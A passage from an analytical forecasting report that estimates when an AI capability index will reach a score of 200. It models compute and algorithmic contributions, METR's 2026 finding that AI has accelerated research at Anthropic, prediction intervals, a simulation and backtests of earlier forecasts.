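The split is much less certain than the slope. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for algorithms alone, mainly because the three families give different values of *k*. The table shows when the trend would reach the illustrative milestone of 200 if training compute stopped growing in December 2026, using each family's split and Epoch's current slope of 14.2 points a year.

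| Family used for *k* | *k* | Algorithms, units a year (95% interval) | Date for 200 with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | December 2030 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | July 2031 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | December 2029 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | December 2030 |

Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 estimate least, but have no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range of 0.1 to 0.5 gives dates from May 2029 to January 2039.

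There is also some doubt about what *b* measures, because it includes the effects of better training data and of any compute that a company uses outside the main training run. The equation assumes that *k* is the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check. All three model families answer without a reasoning stage, so applying their *k* to today's models is an extrapolation.

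### What a compute slowdown would cost

On the average split, compute accounts for 6.5 of the 14.2 points gained each year and algorithms account for the other 7.7. A slowdown in compute therefore delays the milestone but does not prevent it.

| Training compute after December 2026 | Points a year | Date for 200 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.5-fold a year | 14.2 | February 2029 | – |
| Grows 2.1-fold a year | 10.9 | October 2029 | 8 months |
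| Grows 4.5-fold for one more year, then stops | 14.2, then 7.7 | February 2030 | 12 months |
| Stops growing at once | 7.7 | December 2030 | 22 months |

These delays are probably too short. Researchers need compute to try out new algorithms, so a shortage severe enough to stop training runs from growing would slow their experiments too.

Reaching the milestone by the baseline date of February 2029 would take far more money and electricity per training run. At 4.5-fold growth a year, training runs would be about 27 times larger by then. If chips deliver 40% more operations per dollar every year, a run that cost $1 billion in December 2026 would grow to one costing about $13 billion at the milestone. If energy efficiency improves at the same pace and runs take equally long, a run that draws 100 megawatts today would grow to 1.3 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

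Money doesn't look like the first limit. On these assumptions, spending on the largest run has to grow 3.2-fold a year. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Anthropic was also preparing in November 2026 for what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

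There is little public evidence that compute growth has already left its trend. A rough guess based on Anthropic's total computing supply is that training Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations, which is close to the long-run trend. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and saw no sign that training compute, compute for experiments, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress there in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if METR is right, the trend line will only be at about 182 at the end of those 12 months, so METR's finding does not cover the last 18 of the 31 points to the milestone.

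Companies could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a voluntary global slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A six-month halt to all progress would delay the milestone by six months. If companies kept installing chips during the halt and used them all afterwards, the delay would be about three months, because the compute part of the trend would catch up.

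### Reasoning training as a one-time gain

Another argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. Companies began with a small amount of this training, so at first they could increase it quickly without spending much more in total.

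Suppose, using invented figures, that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while total training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. After about 15 months, reinforcement learning takes up half of the total and can then grow hardly faster than the total does, so its growth drops from a hundredfold a year to roughly 4.5-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, as it does in the equation for training compute in general, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning falls by two-thirds.

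The mechanism is sound, but the index does not show the slowdown yet. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so on these figures the fast phase would have ended around December 2025. Since then, the record-holders have improved slightly faster, if anything. Companies may have started from a smaller base or scaled up more slowly than in the example. Gains from another source may also have replaced the original ones.

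The argument also affects the compute scenarios. Ho and colleagues count reasoning models as an algorithmic advance, so part of the rise in *b* may come from a single invention. If nothing comparable follows, algorithmic advances alone would add less than 7.7 points a year, and a stop in compute growth would cause a delay of more than 22 months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI itself is the main candidate for a new source of progress. If models help researchers find better algorithms, those algorithms produce stronger models, which help researchers more. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how far this process had advanced at Anthropic, and it published its conclusions on 5 November.

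According to METR's description, which Zvi quotes, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training, headcount, training compute by area, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The public version therefore relies on the AECI, although METR based its conclusions partly on evidence readers can't see.

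The AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's overall judgement is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. According to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, most but not all of the project's staff hold this view. They had considered a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

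METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI (about 80%, according to Infobae), with a lot of uncertainty. If that share applied to the AECI ratio, other causes alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have brought it to 1.9 times. METR believes that those other causes were probably important in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Staff said that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes progress on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

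If compute supplied 46% of Anthropic's earlier pace, as it did for the public frontier, and continued to add the same amount, algorithmic progress would have to run 2.7 times as fast to raise the total pace 1.9-fold. If compute supplied more than 46%, the required factor would be higher. The public frontier's split may not fit Anthropic, but the size of the required speedup explains why METR's staff found the result surprising.

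METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, automating more research could speed up progress further, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. It may be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks with answers that are easy to check, causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

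### What Anthropic itself reported

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up research rose over the year. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August risk report, AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In September, Zvi reports, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on testing and safety that accompanies a model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The system card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

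These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The August statement compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI. The AECI ratio compares one period with an earlier one, so it includes every cause of faster progress and leaves out any help AI was already giving in the earlier period. For example, a company could double its pace with AI contributing only half the increase.

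METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey had too few respondents and coarse questions. According to KSL, METR also reviewed the August report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Staff give much higher figures than either. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

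The time AI saves can overstate the value gained, because people do extra work when it takes less time. METR (2026) separates the two in a survey of how people use AI at work. Suppose a researcher finishes in an eight-hour day what would have taken 40 hours without AI, a fivefold speed-up. If 30 of those 40 hours are for charts and tools that nobody would have made without AI, the day's output is worth ten hours of ordinary work, a gain of only 25%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift", even if they are not a representative sample. Its author would expect AI progress to come much sooner if the true figure were far above his estimate.

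Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to the same figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

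### The dispute over the cause

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a competing explanation for the acceleration. According to Naam's summary of their work, much of it appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs, and their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

This contradicts METR less than it seems to. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, so more staff, more data and more compute for experiments could still be part of the explanation. The explanations also overlap, because a company that pays for more AI agents is both spending more and using more AI. An economist could count those agents as an input, even though METR counts them as AI assistance.

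Outsiders can't settle the question with what Anthropic has released. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis.

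The cause of the faster pace affects how long it can last. Help from AI should increase as models improve, whereas a burst of spending has to end once growth in revenue or investment can't support it. Suppose the whole frontier speeds up to 1.4 times the present slope, or 19.9 points a year, from December 2026. The trend then reaches 200 in June 2028 if the gain lasts, or in September 2028 if it fades after one year. For a milestone of 250, the dates are January 2031 and March 2032, so the dispute over causes matters much more for distant milestones.

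### One company's pace and the industry's

Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. It is easier to follow a path that competitors have shown to work than to find a new one.

Epoch's public scores give him some support. Between late September 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose at about 22 points a year and the best score from any company at about 18. The earlier pace was 14 points a year, so catching up explains about half of the increase in pace, though only a fifth of Anthropic's total gain. METR's ratios give a similar result, since the lower one, 1.4, leaves less than half of the speed-up. Both comparisons cover short periods.

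A company that improves faster than the leader speeds up the frontier only if it catches up. Suppose company A leads with a score of 160 and gains 14 points a year, while company B starts at 153 and gains 21. In the first year the frontier score rises by 14 points, as it would have without B. By the end of the year both companies are at 174. If B keeps up its pace, the frontier score then rises by 21 points a year.

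Unlike a frontier series, which tracks only the leader, total revenue adds up across companies. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company's own growth rate changes. In a frontier series, the faster company has no effect until it takes the lead, after which the series grows at that company's rate.

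Anthropic has now caught up, so its future pace matters more for the industry's date than its past pace did. If Anthropic alone has doubled its speed, it should soon pull away from its rivals. In late 2026, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Either OpenAI has also sped up, which is plausible because it too uses AI heavily in research, or the acceleration on Anthropic's internal index is only partly visible on the public one. If Anthropic pulls ahead over the next few releases, that would be evidence that the speed-up is specific to Anthropic.

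### Forecasts built from causes

Instead of extending a line, a forecaster can model the causes and let them produce the trend. A very simple version keeps the 6.5 points a year from compute and lets AI speed up the 7.7 points from algorithms as the index rises:

$$\text{slope}=6.5+7.7\times 2^{(y-168.8)/d}$$

The current score is *y*, and *d* is the rise in index points that doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. In December 2026 the formula gives the same 14.2 as before, which already includes whatever help AI provides now. The values of *d* in the table are arbitrary.

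| Speed of algorithmic progress | Date for 200, compute keeps growing | Date for 200, compute growth stops now |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | February 2029 | December 2030 |
| Doubles every 40 points | October 2028 | January 2030 |
| Doubles every 20 points | July 2028 | May 2029 |

In the last row, AI assistance makes up for most of the lost compute growth, so the date is only three months later than the straight-line forecast. Extrapolation could be nearly right even if both causes of the trend changed completely. It could also be almost two years too early if compute stops growing and algorithmic progress does not speed up.

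The AI Futures Project's model applies this principle in much more detail. It tracks compute and human researchers as separate inputs. In the model, AI takes over first the coding and later the choice of experiments, which speeds up research and makes later models more capable. The model also allows for slower growth in compute and staff as the AI industry becomes too large to keep multiplying its spending.

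Checking the causes of the trend lets a forecaster use news that a fitted line leaves out, such as a delayed data centre or a measured gain in researchers' output. It also lets the forecaster allow for a change in the trend before it appears in the scores.

The price is a set of new assumptions, and the hardest concerns how much faster research goes when researchers become more productive but have no more compute for experiments. Economists often write this as

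$$\text{research speed}=L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the researchers' effective output, *E* is the compute for experiments, and α is the weight of the researchers' work. If α is 0.5, a doubling of *L* makes research 1.4 times as fast, and the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make it 3.5 times as fast. If α is 0.3, the same gains give 1.2 and 2.1. The 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic progress calculated above lies between 2.1 and 3.5, so it can't show which α is right, even if the staff's answers were accurate.

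A model of this kind also needs an assumption about how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The index rose 7.7 points a year while companies were adding researchers and compute. If both stayed constant, the pace might slow every year, and better AI might or might not offset that slowdown.

For a milestone two years away, the straight line is a reasonable starting point because it assumes only that the combined effect of all causes stays about the same. A model of the causes can then supply alternatives. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that compute growth halves, which would put the milestone in October 2029, a 30% chance that AI raises the slope 1.4-fold, which would put it in June 2028, and a 50% chance of no change, which would put it in February 2029. Readers who disagree can change the probabilities without fitting a new line. The straight line reaches a score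 of 250 in 2032, but that score would need thousands of times today's compute, and a forecaster has to say where it would come from.

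## Putting error bars on the date and testing the method on past data

The trend line reaches 200 in February 2029, but both the line and the choice of 200 as the milestone score may be wrong. Epoch AI covers part of this uncertainty with a 90% prediction interval around its line. If the trend holds, nine out of ten record-setting models should score inside it. On 3 December 2026, the interval runs from 165.2 to 175.0, with the line at 168.8.

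### How Epoch builds the interval

Epoch AI calculates the interval in four steps:

1. It produces 500 versions of the index by bootstrapping, which means repeating a calculation on resampled data to see how much the answer varies. Each model's score differs a little between versions. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, for example, is 159.3 to 165.8.
2. It fits a straight line to the record-holders in each version, which gives 500 levels and 500 slopes.
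3. It puts a bell-shaped curve around each line, because real models land above and below any trend. The scatter of the models in that version sets the width of the curve.
4. It averages the 500 curves and cuts off the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

In symbols, the chance that a record-setting model released at time *t* scores below *y* is

$$F(y\mid t)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500}F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{y-a_d-b_d\,t}{s_d}\right)$$

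Here $a_d$ and $b_d$ are the intercept and slope of the line in version *d*, and $s_d$ is the typical distance of the models from it. $F_{\nu_d}$ is the Student-*t* distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal distribution. The fatter tails account for the uncertainty in estimating the scatter from only a dozen or so models.

For the published line, the typical distance is 1.2 points. That scatter alone would give an interval of about 2.1 points either side of the line, or about 4 points in all. The December interval is 10 points wide, so most of its width comes from differences in the line's position across the 500 versions.

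The interval also extends 6.2 points up but only 3.6 points down. Its midpoint has risen by 14.9 points a year since September 2024, slightly faster than the line's 14.2, which suggests that the resampled lines tend to be steeper than the published one.

The interval covers errors in the models' scores and the ordinary scatter of models around a trend. It leaves out several other sources of error:

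- **The milestone score.** The interval describes what models will score, not what score an expert-level system would need.
- **A trend break.** Every one of the 500 lines is straight.
- **The choice of benchmarks.** All 500 versions draw on the same collection, so they share its biases.
- **Real work.** A model can score inside the interval and be more or less useful than its score suggests.

It also leaves out part of the error in the slope. With only 13 models, a few lucky or unlucky releases can tilt the line even if Epoch has measured every score perfectly. The textbook formula for predicting a new point allows for this by multiplying the scatter by

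$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where *n* is the number of models, $t_i$ are their release dates and $\bar t$ is the average release date. For December 2026 the factor is 1.2, which hardly matters. By February 2029 it is 2.1.

### From a range of scores to a range of dates

To turn the interval into a range of dates, a forecaster has to find when each edge reaches the milestone. Epoch's table of the interval stops at the start of January 2027. Over the table's last six months or so, the upper edge rises at 16.8 points a year and the lower edge at 13.0. If both edges keep rising at those rates, the upper one reaches 200 in May 2028 and the lower one in August 2029. The range around the February 2029 date therefore extends about nine months earlier and six months later.

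The interval keeps widening as the forecast moves away from the data, so dividing the two halves of the December interval by the slope of 14.2 gives a date range that is too narrow, September 2028 to May 2029.

Neither range is exactly a 90% interval for the date of the first model to score 200. That model will probably score above the trend line, and a model two points above the line reaches 200 seven weeks before the line does.

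### A simulation with four uncertain inputs

Reading dates off the interval still treats the milestone as certain and the trend as unbroken. A short simulation can include both. It needs only a spreadsheet that can draw random numbers:

1. Draw the trend's level on 3 December 2026 from a bell curve centred on 168.8, with a standard deviation of 3. (About two-thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the centre.)
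2. Draw the slope from a bell curve centred on 14.2 points a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5.
3. Draw the milestone score from a bell curve centred on 200, with a standard deviation of 10.
4. Decide at random whether the trend breaks. Two times in three, it doesn't. Otherwise the slope halves or doubles, with equal chances, on a random date in the next two years.
5. Work out when the index reaches the milestone, write down the date, and start again. After several thousand rounds, sort the dates.

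One round might give a level of 170, a slope of 13 points a year, a milestone of 204 and a halving of the slope in December 2027. The index is at 183 when the slope halves. The remaining 21 points take 3.2 years at 6.5 points a year, so the milestone date is February 2031.

The inputs are judgements, and other forecasters may want to substitute their own. The standard deviation of the level roughly matches the width of Epoch's interval. The standard deviation of the slope is more than twice the slope's standard error, to allow for errors in the scores and for the choice of benchmarks. Ten points is a modest allowance for uncertainty in the milestone, since the top-performer level alone could easily be off by 12 points. Epoch found one break in the roughly five years since December 2021, which suggests about a one-in-three chance of another before the line reaches 200.

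With these inputs, the median date barely moves, to the end of January 2029. The spread is much larger than Epoch's interval implies. The table shows the middle 90% of the dates, first with all four inputs varying and then with each one held fixed in turn.

| Inputs that vary | Middle 90% of dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| All four | November 2027 to April 2031 | 42 months |
| All except the milestone, fixed at 200 | April 2028 to October 2030 | 30 months |
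| All except the break, which never happens | November 2027 to June 2030 | 31 months |
| All except the slope | November 2027 to March 2031 | 40 months |
| All except the current level | November 2027 to April 2031 | 41 months |

The milestone score contributes most to the spread, followed closely by the chance of a break. If the milestone score's standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, the chance of a break would contribute the most. Knowing the slope exactly would shorten the range by only two months, so refining the fitted line is less useful than refining the other two inputs.

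The second row is for readers who only want to know when the index will reach 200, whatever that score means. Even that range is twice as long as the one from Epoch's interval, mainly because of the break.

The full range of dates also extends further after the middle date (27 months) than before it (15 months), because halving the pace of progress delays the date by more than doubling the pace brings it forward.

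### September 2024: a forecast made just before a break

Forecasters can check a method like this by hiding recent data, forecasting from the rest, and comparing the forecast with what happened. In the September 2024 test by Ho and colleagues, the forecast underestimated the following year's scores only slightly.

A small error in scores can still mean a large error in dates. GPT-5 scores 150 in Epoch's September 2026 table. On that table's scores, the line through the early leaders would have reached 150 in August 2026 if the forecaster included LLaMA-65B, and in 2033 if not. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

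The forecast would have missed even with a prediction interval. Epoch AI publishes one for non-reasoning models, and in mid-December 2024 it ran from 129.0 to 139.2. OpenAI's o1 came out that week and scored 142.7, which is 3.5 points above the upper bound. Epoch calculated the interval later, from data that included five models released after o1-mini, so a forecaster in September 2024 would have had only half the models. The interval described non-reasoning models reasonably well, but those models were no longer setting the record scores.

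### Autumn 2026: the first new models after the fit

The trend for reasoning models has been tested more recently. Epoch took its data on 1 September 2026, and the newest record-holder in the fit was Claude Fable 5, from 9 June, so the line's values for all later records are real predictions.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The trend line predicted a score of 165.3 for that day, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch scored the model at 167, which was about six weeks ahead of the trend but well inside the interval.

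OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The line was then at 168.2 and the upper edge of the interval was at 174.3. The best available figure for the model's score is 174, almost six points above the line and only just inside the interval.

That figure is second-hand. It is Globaia's score for Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch reportedly puts level with Astra. A near-tie is plausible. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the two models tie at 62 on the Artificial Analysis index when Fable 5.2 runs at its second-highest setting, though Fable leads at its highest. Until Epoch's own table confirms the 174, it is too uncertain to decide whether the model was inside the interval, and a score of 174.4 would round to 174 but be outside.

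Later refits make the comparison harder still, because they can change every score except those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as 161 and 160. By September they had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI table to 153.1.

Between June and September, Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 grew from about 11 points to 12.5, although neither model had changed. If refits since September have stretched the upper part of the scale by the same proportion again, the trend line's level on 17 November would be 170.6 in the new scores instead of 168.2. A score of 174 would then be an unremarkable three points or so above the line. A proper test of the trend requires refitting the line to the models released up to June, using their scores on the latest version of the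 index, and comparing it with the autumn models' scores on that same version.

If the autumn scores are comparable with the September table, they make the forecast date earlier. Adding 167 for September and 174 for November to the 13 earlier records raises the slope to 15.6 points a year. The new line reaches 200 in October 2028, four months before the baseline date.

These results could hardly have fallen below the forecast interval. A model counts only if it beats the previous record, which on 3 September was 162.5, already above the interval's lower edge. A slowdown would show up as a long wait for the next record, which the interval doesn't measure.

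There are also too few results to check whether the 90% interval really covers 90% of outcomes. Three independent models would all fall inside a true 90% interval 73% of the time, and inside an 80% interval 51% of the time. The autumn models are not independent, since two are versions of OpenAI's Astra.

The forecast in the Rosetta paper provides a longer test. Ho and colleagues' straight-line projection to October 2028 passes through an ECI of about 164 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which put the frontier two to three months ahead of a forecast made almost a year earlier. Converting between the two scales adds some error, but the straight line predicted progress over that year well.

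### Forecasting agent benchmarks a year ahead

A related method was published earlier, in February 2025. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, would score on three benchmarks. Its approach reverses the index method, first extrapolating a general capability score and then using an S-curve to convert it into a score on a particular test.

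They compared six ways of doing this. Two predict the benchmark score directly from the release date or the training compute. The other four first estimate a capability score, then use it to predict the benchmark score. The capability score was either PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark results that explains the most variation between models, or Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers on the website Chatbot Arena.

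To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then added that group to the data and repeated. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
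|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Going through PC-1 cut the error by a third for forecasts that start from dates. This supports the idea behind a capability index, since a straight trend in overall ability predicted individual tests better than a curve fitted to each test alone. The support is limited because each group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The poor result for Elo with training compute also shows that an extra step can add error.

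Pimpale and colleagues used the route from release date through Elo for their real forecasts because companies had largely stopped publishing training compute. Almost every leading model also had an Elo rating, while some lacked the necessary benchmark scores. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering, where a score of 1.0 is the expert baseline.

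| Benchmark | January 2026, simple tools | January 2026, best tools | Target and central date | 95% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90%, March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90%, December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0, December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best tools. An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62% with the best public set-up. With the simple tools, the forecast date for 90% was January 2028, almost two years later than with the best tools. Anyone checking such a forecast has to know which set-up it assumes.

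By June 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 95%, from Claude Fable 5, according to *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), a tracker that compiles results from other websites. So the frontier passed 90% no more than about three months after the central date, well inside the interval. An S-curve through the two forecasts for the best tools (87% in January and 90% in March) gives about 93% for June, two points below the real score. A June result can't check the January forecast, but a two-point error after 16 months is impressive, especially as Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the gains from reasoning and might be too conservative.

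A correct forecast for this benchmark did not show when AI would master software engineering. *AI Benchmark Report* also lists Claude Fable 5 at 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and at 29% on its most difficult part. A forecaster who had treated 90% on SWE-bench Verified as "expert programmer" would have predicted the date of that score about right but overestimated what AI could do by then.

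The RE-Bench forecast comes closest to predicting a milestone that matters outside the test, because human experts set the baseline. It is also by far the least certain. Its interval is so wide, at almost eight years, that it would count as correct under nearly any view of AI progress.

### How far ahead the tests reach

The autumn 2026 models tested predictions made three to six months ahead. The September 2024 exercise covered a year, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast covered about 16 months. The forecast for a score of 200 extends 26 months from December 2026, longer than any of these tests, so a break in the trend could cause a larger error.

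All of these forecasts could also be checked against public benchmark scores. Nobody has yet tested an index-based date for a contested milestone, such as an AI system that can do a domain expert's job. To allow such a test, the forecaster would have to publish in advance the index score that represents the milestone and the evidence that would show whether a model with that score can do the job. If the index reached that score on time but the model couldn't do the job, the forecaster would have predicted the trend correctly but chosen the wrong score for the milestone. A record of accurate score forecasts could not have revealed that mistake.
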